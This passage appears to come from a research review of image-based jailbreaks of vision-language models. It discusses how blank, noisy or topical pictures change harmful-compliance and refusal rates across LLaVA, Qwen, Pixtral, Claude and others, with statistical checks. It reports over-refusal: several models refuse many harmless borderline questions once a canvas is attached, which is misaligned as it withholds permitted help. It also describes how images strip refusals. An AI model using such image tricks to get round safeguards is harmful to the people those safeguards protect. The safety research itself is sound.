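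They then mixed the pictures with Gaussian noise at four strengths. At 100% the model received only noise, and the harmful scene became progressively more visible at 75%, 50% and 25%. They also used the clean picture, both on its own and with the harmful keyword printed alongside it. They counted a reply as harmful only if at least two of three judges (a keyword rule and two safety classifiers) agreed.

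Harmful compliance rose as more of the scene became visible. At the upper end of the series, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 77.3% of the instructions when it received the clean pictures and with 84.9% when the keyword was printed alongside them. Wei and colleagues plot the rates for the noisy pictures but don't print the values.

The design has an advantage over comparing, say, white squares with photographs. LLaVA-1.5 turns each image into 576 image tokens, and the picture under the noise stays the same, so the steps differ only in how much of it the model can recognise. But the series cannot separate the effect of a harmful scene from the effect of a recognisable one. To do that, Wei and colleagues would have had to fade in harmless pictures as well.

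Liu and colleagues added noise to harmless photographs. Removing the noise changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate by only about 4 points, up on one prompt set and down on the other. This is limited evidence that recognising an ordinary scene matters much less than recognising a harmful one.

More harmful content in the image doesn't always lead to more compliance. Wei and colleagues also tested InternVL-Chat-19B, a larger open model, which complied with 38.9% of the same instructions when given the generated pictures and 31.7% when the pictures came with the printed keyword. On two other sets of questions, the keyword raised its compliance rate. A plainly written harmful word in the image may sometimes help trigger a refusal, though Wei and colleagues don't examine this.

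### Relevance, with the text held constant

Pictures of a harmful subject also differ from ordinary photographs in that they match the question. Wei and colleagues measured this match with CLIP and tested its effect in two ways.

They first divided the samples in each of three datasets into groups with low, medium and high similarity between text and picture. Compliance was higher in the groups with greater similarity. But the groups contain different questions, and some subjects are both easier to draw and easier to get answers about, so this result is only weak evidence about the pictures' effect.

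The other test used the same 750 instructions in every group, so differences in wording could not affect the comparison. HADES has five generated pictures for each instruction. Wei and colleagues ranked the five by their similarity to the text and put all the pictures of the same rank in one group. Compliance again rose with similarity.

All five pictures were attempts at the same subject, so this compares closer and looser matches rather than topical and unrelated pictures. A low-ranked picture may be a failed attempt by the generator to draw what the text describes. For a harmful instruction, a closer match usually shows more of the harm, so the similarity series and the noise series may measure much the same thing. LLaVA-1.5 also uses CLIP as its image encoder, so a picture with high CLIP similarity is likely to convey its subject clearly to the backbone.

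Separating the effect of an image's relevance from the effect of its harmfulness requires harmful images that don't match the question. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) came close to this by taking scenes generated for one harmful question and pairing them with another. The matched and mismatched conditions used byte-identical written instructions and had the same layout and level of visual detail. On Qwen3-VL-8B, with 313 questions and three replies to each, the mismatch lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 12 percentage points.

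This is good evidence that relevance can matter by itself, but it is narrow. The scenes were part of composite attack images in which other parts carried the request, so an ordinary topical picture might have a different effect. The other models in the study showed either no detectable effect or results that are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues also found that different judges disagreed by roughly 10 points, almost as much as the 12-point effect. They mention, but don't test, the possibility that a harmful scene unrelated to the question might make a model more cautious. The effect would then come from mismatched pictures restoring some refusals rather than matching ones removing them.

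### A benchmark where topical pictures lowered the rate

The results in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) seem to contradict all this. They used MM-SafetyBench, a set of questions in 13 areas from illegal activity to financial advice, and calculated harmful-compliance rates, in per cent, using a keyword rule.

| Model | Text alone | Generated topical picture | Change |
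|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2 | 45.4 | −3.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7 | 48.0 | −4.7 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6 | 43.3 | −3.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2 | 37.8 | +2.6 |

(They also list Qwen-VL-7B, at 49.2% and 49.3%. Its text-only rates match LLaVA-1.5-7B's in one area after another, which looks like a copying error.)

The change column combines the effect of adding an image with the effect of removing the harmful words from the text, so it is not a refusal loss. The text-only question names the harmful thing. In the picture condition, the question refers to it indirectly, for instance as "this product", and the model has to identify it from the picture.

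Taking out the words could raise or lower the rate. If a model learned to refuse particular words, removing them should make refusal less likely. But the model may also fail to work out what the question is about, and then it cannot give a harmful answer even if it does not refuse. Wei and colleagues point out that a picture can show a weapon much more easily than fraud or a breach of privacy. The keyword rule makes the rate harder to interpret, because it counts a harmless reply to a misunderstood question as compliance.

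Wei and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how much the rewording matters, because the team used the same judges and the same type of picture for the direct and the reworded questions. Each picture combined a generated scene with the harmful keyword in print. The table shows harmful-compliance rates in per cent.

| Model | HADES, direct | HADES, reworded | MM-SafetyBench, direct | MM-SafetyBench, reworded |
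|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 | 67.0 | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 | 66.8 | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 | 67.7 | 73.1 | 47.7 |

Rewording lowered the rate in five of the six comparisons and more than doubled it in the sixth. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, the rate fell by 14 points. A drop of that size could easily hide a loss of refusal behind the 3.8-point fall that Zou and colleagues recorded. The effect of rewording may have been even stronger in their experiment, since their generated pictures had no printed keyword to help the model identify the subject.

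When Wei and colleagues kept the direct questions and attached a generated picture without the keyword, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 80.6% of them. This rate can't be compared directly with the text-only rate of 49.2% from Zou and colleagues, because the two studies used different judges. Still, the result doesn't suggest that topical pictures make LLaVA safer when the text stays the same.

The averages in Zou and colleagues' table also hide large rises and falls in individual areas. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate rose from 10.2% to 25.1% for illegal activity and from 8.7% to 19.5% for hate speech, but fell from 59.6% to 18.8% for malware and from 95.5% to 59.5% for political lobbying. Malware and political lobbying account for the entire overall decline, as the average of the other 11 areas rises from 44.1% to 46.5%. MiniGPT-4-7B's average also declines only because of these two areas, and without them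 it rises by about 2.7 points.

Four more areas (legal, financial and health advice, and government decisions) had text-only rates between 82% and 97% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so adding an image could not weaken refusal much further. Zou and colleagues leave these areas and political lobbying out of their analysis of the model's internals because the models handle them badly even as plain text.

### How much comes from any image, and how much from its content

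An experiment can separate the effect of adding any image from the effect of its content only if it runs the same text alone, with an unrelated image, and with a topical picture. Li, Guo and colleagues' blank-image study of LLaVA-1.5 did this. Pictures of the harmful subject raised compliance by 42 points, of which a blank image alone accounts for 28 and the content for the other 14. Wei and colleagues report almost the same figure, 28.13%, for the effect of a blank image on this dataset.

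The toxic-sentence test in *MultiTrust* has the same three conditions, but it measures refusals directly, so a lower figure here means the model refused less often.

| Model | Refusals, text alone (%) | Unrelated image (%) | Topical picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.8 | 18.1 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 65.0 | 31.7 | 18.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 76.2 | 32.2 | 8.8 |
| CogVLM | 66.2 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
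| LLaVA-NeXT | 72.5 | 78.6 | 56.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | 28.8 | 50.8 | 21.2 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 22.5 | 63.3 | 51.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Unrelated images lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate by 51 points, and using relevant images lowered it by another 8. For the larger version, the corresponding drops were 33 and 13 points. In another experiment, Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a blank image alone raised the 7B model's rate of harmful compliance from 37% to 76%.

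This division does not hold for every model. In LLaVA-NeXT, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4-13B, unrelated images raised the refusal rate. Across the 17 open models in *MultiTrust*, unrelated images lowered it in 10 and raised it in 6. The effect of content is more uniform, with 14 of the 17 models refusing less often with topical pictures than with unrelated ones. The direction of the content effect is therefore easier to predict in an untested model, although content accounts for the smaller part of the loss in LLaVA-1.5.

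Even for LLaVA-1.5, comparing effects in percentage points may understate the importance of content, because a topical picture can only remove refusals that remain after the effect of having any image at all. On HADES, LLaVA-1.5 left 74% of the instructions unanswered as plain text. The blank image removed 38% of those non-answers, and harmful content then removed 31% of the remainder, which is not a much smaller share. In the toxic-sentence test, the corresponding shares are 51% and 41% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and 74% and 45% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

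## How consistently the effect replicates, on LLaVA and on newer models

Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues published their blank-image results as totals, which don't show which questions had different outcomes. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected paired results from ten models, six open and four commercial. They included LLaVA-1.5-7B as a retest, expecting a blank image to increase its harmful compliance because Wei and colleagues had already reported a rise of about 28 points.

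### A hundred harmful requests, with and without a white canvas

The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark containing harmless questions that sound dangerous and a set of harmful ones. Each model received the same 100 harmful requests, once as text alone and once with a plain white image. Zhang and colleagues used no system message (the background instructions that often precede a conversation) and added no safety filter. gpt-5-mini judged the responses using the grading instructions from HarmBench, another safety benchmark.

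Zhang and colleagues sent the two versions of each test as separate batches within one job, so a brief server problem could have affected one more than the other. To check for this, they shuffled harmless questions with and without the canvas into a single batch and ran it on three models. The effect of the canvas differed from the separate-batch result by at most 4 points.

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 37 of the harmful requests as text and 76 with the canvas. The paired results are unusually one-sided:

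| | Answered with canvas | Not answered with canvas |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered as text** | 37 | 0 |
| **Not answered as text** | 39 | 24 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 39 requests whose outcome changed and treats each one as a coin toss. The chance that all 39 change towards compliance is 0.5³⁹. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, in which all 39 change towards refusal, so

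p = 2 × 0.5³⁹ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹²,

or about one in 275 billion.

When some requests change each way, the test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one. Compliance in Pixtral-12B, an open model from Mistral AI, rose from 48% to 81%, with 37 requests changing towards compliance and 4 changing back. In 41 coin tosses, 112,792 of the 2⁴¹ possible sequences have four or fewer tails. Doubling that share to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁷.

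These p-values are small enough to rule out chance, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. With only 100 requests, the 95% interval around LLaVA's 39-point loss runs from roughly 30 to 49 points. For Pixtral, Zhang and colleagues give an interval of 22 to 43 points.

### Ten models, and no common direction

The table gives harmful-compliance rates in per cent. The fifth column shows how many requests each model answered only with the canvas and how many only without it, where the paper reports these counts.

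| Model | Text alone | White canvas | Change (points) | Newly answered / no longer answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37 | 76 | +39 | 39 / 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48 | 81 | +33 | 37 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 7 | +3 | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 / 2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 2 | −3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 13 | −1 | 5 / 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 1 | −5 | 0 / 5 |
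| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 5 | −6 | 0 / 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 0 | −18 | 0 / 18 |

The first six models are open, and the last four run on their makers' servers. Only LLaVA and Pixtral clearly lost refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran 69 tests in their main analysis, which makes a few low p-values likely by chance, but both of these results remain significant even after correcting for all 69.

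Pixtral's increase was nearly as large, 30 points instead of 33, when a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the same stored replies. Zhang and colleagues also compared gpt-5-mini's harm verdicts with human labels on 100 replies, 32 of them from Pixtral. Agreement was fairly good, at 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some of LLaVA's 39 changed verdicts may come from replies that became harmful by losing a warning rather than a refusal. In an example from the paper, the text-only reply to a request about phishing warned that the activity was illegal and unethical before answering, while the reply with the canvas went straight to a detailed guide. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the canvas removes the model's safety framing without changing its knowledge. They don't count how many replies changed this way.

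### What the flat results can rule out

When the requests were sent as plain text, the three Qwen models and InternVL3 answered only 2% to 5% of them. Compliance could hardly fall any further, so the test couldn't have detected an image making these models safer. A large rise would still have been visible. On the VLSafe questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B also started from about 2%, and a blank image raised its rate by 55 points. The Qwen models and InternVL3 showed no such rise in this test.

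A sample of 100 requests could still have missed a small loss of refusal. The 95% intervals for the change are −4.5 to +4.5 points for Qwen2-VL, −2.7 to +9.3 for Qwen2.5-VL and −6.1 to +3.7 for Qwen3-VL. A model that refuses these requests very firmly might also become slightly less firm without answering any more of them.

Wei and colleagues' tests provide another limit for the Qwen models, on much larger prompt sets. They attached generated pictures with the harmful keyword printed alongside, and measured these harmful-compliance rates in per cent:

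| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9 | 20.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 | 17.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 |

(RedTeam2K is the set of 2,000 harmful questions behind JailBreakV-28K.)

These rates have no matching text-only baselines, but a refusal loss can't exceed the rate with an image. Qwen3-VL's loss on HADES is therefore at most 2.4 points, even with pictures of the harmful subject. Qwen2-VL's loss could be as large as 14.9 points, which would be noticeable.

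### Harder requests change the answer for Qwen3-VL

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL on requests it refuses less reliably. They presented 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench in plain words and in three disguised forms taken from published attacks. They added the same white canvas to each request and left the text unchanged.

| Form of the request | Text alone (%) | White canvas (%) | Newly answered / no longer answered | p |
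|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17 | 7 | 0 / 10 | 0.002 |
| Set theory | 52 | 40 | 7 / 19 | 0.029 |
| Formal logic | 51 | 46 | 11 / 16 | 0.442 |
| Code | 63 | 73 | 16 / 6 | 0.052 |

For the ten requests that changed, Qwen3-VL opened with a refusal in the plain form but then supplied the harmful material. With the canvas, it refused and stopped there. This is the only result in the table that remains statistically significant after correction for four tests.

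The 10-point increase in compliance for requests written as code could be chance if taken alone. But the canvas also lowered compliance by 10 points for plain requests, and a rough calculation suggests the 20-point difference between the two effects is much larger than chance would likely produce. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on how a request is written, even within one model, so it is risky to call Qwen3-VL unaffected based on its flat result on OR-Bench.

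### Commercial models

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 18 requests as text and none with the canvas. If the canvas had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in 131,000 trials. A second judge, gpt-5-nano, also found a drop of 18 points.

The drops for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are less certain. GPT-4o mini's five changes all went in the same direction, but the lowest p-value five changes can give is 0.063, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Flash-Lite's six changes give p = 0.031, which would not be significant after correction for four commercial models. Some passages of the paper describe all four as becoming stricter, but Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 14 answers to 13, with changes in both directions.

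OpenAI's GPT-4V also lost no refusals in Li and colleagues' 2024 study. Gemini Pro Vision did lose refusals, but its text-only score was doubtful, so the contrast with Gemini 2.5 is not good evidence that Google fixed a weakness.

The same kind of canvas also made three of the four commercial models refuse many more harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so a fall in harmful compliance does not necessarily mean that a model is judging harm better.

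### What separates the models that lose refusals

Whether a model is open or commercial doesn't explain the split, since Pixtral and Qwen3-VL are both open and Zhang and colleagues ran them with the same software. Model size doesn't explain it either, because LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are about the same size.

Safety training with images is a more plausible reason. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) note in *Seeing the Threat* that LLaVA-1.5 got its safety behaviour mainly from its language backbone. Makers of newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, have added safety training after connecting the image encoder to the backbone. Such training could teach a model to refuse whether or not an image is present.

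This fits LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, but comparing ten finished models cannot show that it is the cause, because newer releases also differ in their encoders, backbones and training data. Zhang and colleagues describe LLaVA and Pixtral as weakly aligned, which fits their text-only rates of 37% and 48%. But a low text-only rate does not guarantee safety with images, as LLaVA's results on VLSafe show.

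### LLaVA-1.5-7B across studies

LLaVA-1.5-7B is the best test of replication because several teams have given it blank images. *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about restoring refusals, provides another pair of measurements. Qin Liu led both this study and the earlier one that used VLSafe and JailbreakLLMs.

The *VLM-GUARD* experiment used MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful instructions on topics such as theft, tax fraud and cyberbullying. It also used 100 jailbreak prompts, made by placing 20 of these instructions inside each of five deceptive prompts. The experiment used Llama Guard to evaluate the replies.

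The table collects the blank-image results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column divides the drop in refusals by the share of requests that the model left unanswered when given text alone. For example, LLaVA left 63% of Zhang and colleagues' text-only requests unanswered, and adding a blank image lowered that share by 39 points, which is 62% of the original 63.

| Study | Prompts | Judge | Text alone (%) | Blank image (%) | Refusal loss (points) | Share of non-answers lost (%) |
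|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | VLSafe, 888 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.91 | 56.87 | 54.96 | 56 |
| Zhang and colleagues | OR-Bench harmful split, 100 | gpt-5-mini | 37 | 76 | 39 | 62 |
| Wei and colleagues | HADES, 750 | not stated for this figure | – | – | 28.13 | – |
| Li and colleagues | HADES, 750 | Beaver-dam-7B | 26.13 | 54.13 | 28.00 | 38 |
| Li and colleagues, LoRA version | HADES, 750 | Beaver-dam-7B | 26.67 | 51.73 | 25.06 | 34 |
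| Liu and colleagues, *VLM-GUARD* | MaliciousInstruct, 100 | Llama Guard | 15 | 34 | 19 | 22 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | JailbreakLLMs, 330 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.73 | 23.94 | 11.21 | 13 |
| Liu and colleagues, *VLM-GUARD* | jailbreak prompts, 100 | Llama Guard | 42 | 46 | 4 | 7 |

Refusal fell in every measurement, by 4 to 55 points. The 4-point result is too small to count as a replication. Even if four prompts changed towards compliance and none changed back, chance would produce a split that uneven once in eight trials. The 19-point result is much stronger evidence, because even in the least favourable case, where the model answered none of the instructions both times, chance would produce such a split slightly less than once in 100 trials.

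Wei and colleagues' figure probably shouldn't count as an independent replication either. They mention it in their introduction without giving the two rates behind it. On 750 instructions, 28.13 points is 211 additional answers, and Li and colleagues found 210 on the same instructions. It would be a striking coincidence for two experiments with different judges to get such close results, though it is possible. Without that figure and the LoRA version, the table has six measurements from three research teams.

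### Plain requests lose more than jailbreak prompts

The choice of prompts is the best-supported explanation for why the effect varies in size. Both of Liu's studies tested two prompt sets with the same model and judge. The loss was 55 points with one set and 11 with the other in one study, and 19 and 4 in the other study. Both times, the smaller loss came from prompts that already used some trick to get past refusals.

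Throughout the table, losses are larger on plain harmful requests (19 to 55 points) than on jailbreak prompts (4 to 11 points). The *VLM-GUARD* comparison is especially useful because its jailbreak prompts contain instructions from MaliciousInstruct, so the harmful subjects are much the same and the main change is the text around them.

One possible reason is that a jailbreak prompt already removes the weaker refusals without an image. LLaVA answered 15% of the plain MaliciousInstruct instructions and 42% of the jailbreak prompts, so the refusals that remained with the jailbreak prompts may have been the firmest. This explanation fits JailbreakLLMs less well, because LLaVA answered only 13% of those prompts as text. Jailbreak prompts also tend to be long, which may reduce the image's influence on the reply. None of these studies tests either explanation.

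The loss also varies among the plain prompt sets. VLSafe may be so sensitive because its prompts resemble LLaVA's visual training data, but the HADES results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Li and colleagues built each HADES instruction around a harmful keyword that a picture could show, yet the loss was 28 points, smaller than the 39 points on OR-Bench, which was designed for text models. Different judges could account for some of this gap, so the comparison weakens the explanation without disproving it.

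### Different baselines explain only part of the spread

The last column of the table adjusts for the different baselines, which brings the two largest results closer together. LLaVA's non-answers fell by 56% on VLSafe and by 62% on Zhang and colleagues' requests.

The remaining shares still range from 7% to 38%. The results also differ when measured as odds (the number of answered requests divided by the number unanswered). A blank image multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 68 on VLSafe, 5 on the OR-Bench requests and 3 on HADES. VLSafe's ratio is so large because its baseline is very low. The choice of scale can therefore change which result looks largest, but no simple rescaling makes the effects the same size.

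### A judge can change the size of the loss

Zhang and colleagues argue that a consistently strict or lenient judge shifts both rates by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. This is true for some errors but not all.

Suppose a judge correctly flags a share *s* of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If the true harmful-compliance rate is *h*, the judge reports

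measured rate = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *h*.

When an image raises the true rate from *h*₀ to *h*₁, the *f* at the front cancels, which leaves

measured loss = (*s* − *f*) × (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

A judge that catches only half of the harmful replies and never flags a harmless one would still find a loss, but would measure a true loss of 50 points as 25. Two studies could therefore report quite different losses from identical replies, even if neither judge treated image and text conditions differently.

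The choice of judge made little difference for Pixtral, where two judges gave 33 and 30 points. It could matter more for LLaVA, because many of its replies fall between a refusal and full compliance.

Ren and colleagues tested models with requests drawn as text in a picture, which is a different setting from a blank image. LLaVA-1.5 complied without refusing in 48% of cases, and in another 30% it refused but still gave some guidance. Its harmful-compliance rate is therefore 48% if a judge counts these mixed replies as refusals and 78% if it counts them as harmful.

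Off-topic replies can affect the measured rate even more. On the same test, Llama 3.2 Vision refused 12% of requests, complied with 4% and did neither for 84%, so a rule that counts every non-refusal as harmful would give a rate of 88% instead of 4%. Most of the blank-image measurements above rely on judges of harm, so partly harmful replies are a greater concern for those measurements than off-topic ones.

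Differences between judges cannot explain the whole table, because each of Liu's studies found a four- to fivefold difference with a single judge. But nobody can say how much of the gap between 19, 28, 39 and 55 points comes from the judges until all the judges grade the same replies. Zhang and colleagues released the verdicts and the judge's reasoning but withheld the harmful replies for safety, so outsiders can't regrade them.

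### Prompt format, reply length and sample size

The chat template is the fixed text that marks where a user's turn begins and ends. Zhang and colleagues used LLaVA's default template, and Wei and colleagues used the one supplied with the model's software. A study that used another template or added system instructions could have a different baseline level of refusal.

In *VLM-GUARD*, Liu and colleagues repeated their tests with two kinds of safety instructions added to the prompt, which gives some idea of how much the surrounding text matters. The table shows LLaVA's harmful-compliance rates, in per cent, without an image and with a blank one.

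| Added instructions | MaliciousInstruct | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 → 34 | 42 → 46 |
| Reminder to act responsibly | 12 → 32 | 38 → 41 |
| Instruction to put safety before helpfulness | 10 → 24 | 19 → 35 |

The loss of refusals on plain instructions stayed between 14 and 20 points. On the jailbreak prompts, it rose from 4 to 16 points under the stronger safety instruction, which had restored many text-only refusals. That fits the idea that a blank image has little effect on jailbreak prompts partly because those prompts have already removed the refusals the image could affect. With 100 prompts per test and no published paired results, the exact changes are uncertain, but they show that the text around a request can alter the measured effect even when the request, model, image and judge stay the same.

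Differences in decoding, the way software chooses each next token, probably matter less. Zhang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both turned off random sampling. Replies can still vary a little, and Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on one set of harmless questions ranged from 51% to 54% across three text-only runs. That variation is too small to explain the difference between an 11-point loss and a 55-point loss.

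The maximum reply length might matter more. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens, while Wei and colleagues capped replies at 128 in their main tests. A reply that gives harmful details only after a long warning could look safe when cut off at 128 tokens. If attaching an image removes the warning, the harmful details would come earlier, and the short limit would exaggerate how much the image weakens refusal. Grading both the full replies and their first 128 tokens would test this.

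Sample size also makes the smaller differences uncertain. The 19-point result on MaliciousInstruct has a 95% margin of error of between about 8 and 13 points either way, depending on how many instructions changed in each direction. That makes it compatible with the 28 points on HADES but not with the 55 points on VLSafe.

### Little evidence for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP

For MiniGPT-4, the main blank-image result is still the 6-point loss that Li and colleagues reported, part of which may come from a change in prompt format. Of the 45 additional answers, 31 were about animal abuse and financial crime, while the number about self-harm fell from two to none.

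*MultiTrust* found the opposite effect in its toxic-sentence test, where unrelated images made MiniGPT-4-13B refuse much more often. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the model version, task and images all differed, but together they leave even the direction of the effect uncertain. Zou and colleagues also paired harmful texts with blank images on MiniGPT-4-7B, mainly to study the model's activations.

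The evidence for InstructBLIP is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues and both of Liu's studies left it out, JailBreakV-28K had no text-only condition, and in *MultiTrust*'s test InstructBLIP refused none of the requests, even without an image. To measure how much images weaken its refusals, researchers would first need to find harmful requests that it reliably refuses as plain text.

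## Harmless questions refused because an image is attached

Attaching a white canvas raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests by 39 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 18. To learn what changed in each model, researchers also need to test harmless questions, especially ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. LLaVA may have become more willing to answer everything, or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Claude may have become better at spotting harm, or more likely to refuse any request.

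### Willingness and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures the two things separately. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. They count the refusal of a harmful request as a hit and the refusal of a harmless one as a false alarm. With a hit rate *H* and a false-alarm rate *F*, they calculate

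*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. The criterion *c* measures the model's reluctance to refuse, so a lower *c* means it refuses more requests of both kinds. An image that affected only this reluctance would change *c* but not *d′*.

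Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system message rather than attaching images. Across 13 language models, the message had a much larger and more consistent effect on *c* than on *d′*. A blank image could plausibly work the same way, making a model more or less likely to refuse overall.

### Three sets of harmless questions

Zhang and colleagues ran their paired comparison on three sets of 100 harmless questions. The neutral set has ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The borderline set has questions from OR-Bench that sound toxic but aren't. The topic-matched set is the harmless part of JailbreakBench, which covers the same topics as that benchmark's harmful requests.

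The table gives refusal rates in per cent, first for text alone and then with a blank canvas.

| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Topic-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 4 → 13 | – |
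| Qwen2-VL-7B | – | 72 → 80 | – |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 → 3 | 48 → 55 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | – |
| Pixtral-12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | 10 → 2 | – |

Claude refused half of the borderline questions only because of the canvas, yet its answers to neutral questions hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the canvas moves the threshold for refusing sensitive questions and doesn't make models cautious about everything. Flash-Lite is an exception, since it also refused 13 more neutral questions. (The paper marks that increase as p ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which so few changes cannot produce. Even if all 13 went the same way, p would be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is still strong evidence.)

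Zhang and colleagues rank the topic-matched questions as the most sensitive of the three sets, but in Claude and GPT-4o mini, the canvas added fewer refusals on these questions than on the borderline ones.

The borderline sample was also too narrow, because OR-Bench's file lists questions by category and the first 100 covered only deception and harassment. Zhang and colleagues therefore retested three of the commercial models with 30 questions from each of the benchmark's ten categories. Refusals rose by 52 percentage points in Claude, 36 in GPT-4o mini and 35 in Flash-Lite, so the original sample had not exaggerated the effect. They rose in all 30 combinations of model and category, and 26 of these increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude's refusals of harmless questions about deception rose from 7% to 87%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second judge of the same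 replies, the increases were 57, 34 and 35 points.

Zhang and colleagues calculate how much worse a harmful answer would have to be than a mistaken refusal for the canvas to be worthwhile. If 1% of requests are harmful, there are 99 harmless requests for each harmful one, and Claude's figures give 99 × 51 / 18, or about 280 times worse. But this calculation applies the 51-point increase in refusals of borderline questions to all harmless requests. If most of them are neutral, the canvas causes far fewer mistaken refusals than this assumes, because it barely affected Claude's answers to neutral questions.

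### Most open models barely move

Qwen3-VL-8B is the only open model in the table with an effect as large as those of the commercial models. Zhang and colleagues chose it for further study because it stood out in a scan of five open models, where its refusals rose by 32 points. Two further runs gave increases of 28 and 29 points, even though a model chosen for an extreme result will often look less extreme when retested.

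The older Qwen models show no clear increase in refusals, so the behaviour seems to have started with the newest of the three generations tested. However, Qwen2-VL already refused 72% of the questions as plain text, which left little room for an increase. Zhang and colleagues can't say which differences between the releases caused the behaviour.

Refusals by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, rose 9 points, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Zhang and colleagues used the model mainly to check whether hosting mattered. They ran the same weights on their own machine and through Amazon's commercial service, and the canvas added 7 points both times. The effect therefore doesn't require commercial hosting software, but it is too small in Gemma to show whether hosting contributes to the much larger increases in Claude and GPT-4o mini.

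LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, refused less often with the canvas. It answered nine questions it had refused as text and refused one it had answered. This difference (p = 0.02) is also not significant after correction. LLaVA refused few harmless questions as text, so its refusals could fall only slightly even if it became much more likely to answer.

Signal detection theory puts changes in refusal rate near 0% and near 50% on a common scale. The next table applies its formulas to Zhang and colleagues' borderline questions and their harmful requests from the same benchmark. Any harmful request that a model left unanswered counts as a refusal. To avoid infinite values at 0% and 100%, the table adds half a refusal to each count and one question to each total.

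| Model | *d′*, text → canvas | *c*, text → canvas |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.59 → 1.27 | 0.47 → 1.33 |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.75 → 1.10 | 0.83 → 1.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.89 → 1.27 | −1.02 → −1.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.41 → 2.01 | 0.00 → −0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.68 → 2.27 | −0.18 → −1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.06 → 2.25 | 0.13 → −1.45 |

In LLaVA and Claude, the criterion (*c*) changed much more than discrimination (*d′*), but in opposite directions. LLaVA seems mostly to have become more likely to answer questions, harmful or not, and Claude more likely to refuse them. Pixtral and Qwen3-VL are less clear, because *d′* fell by about as much as *c* changed. With only 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, most of these *d′* values are uncertain by half a unit or more, and the two sets were graded with different instructions. Discrimination may have fallen modestly in every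 model except perhaps Claude, but these data can't establish that.

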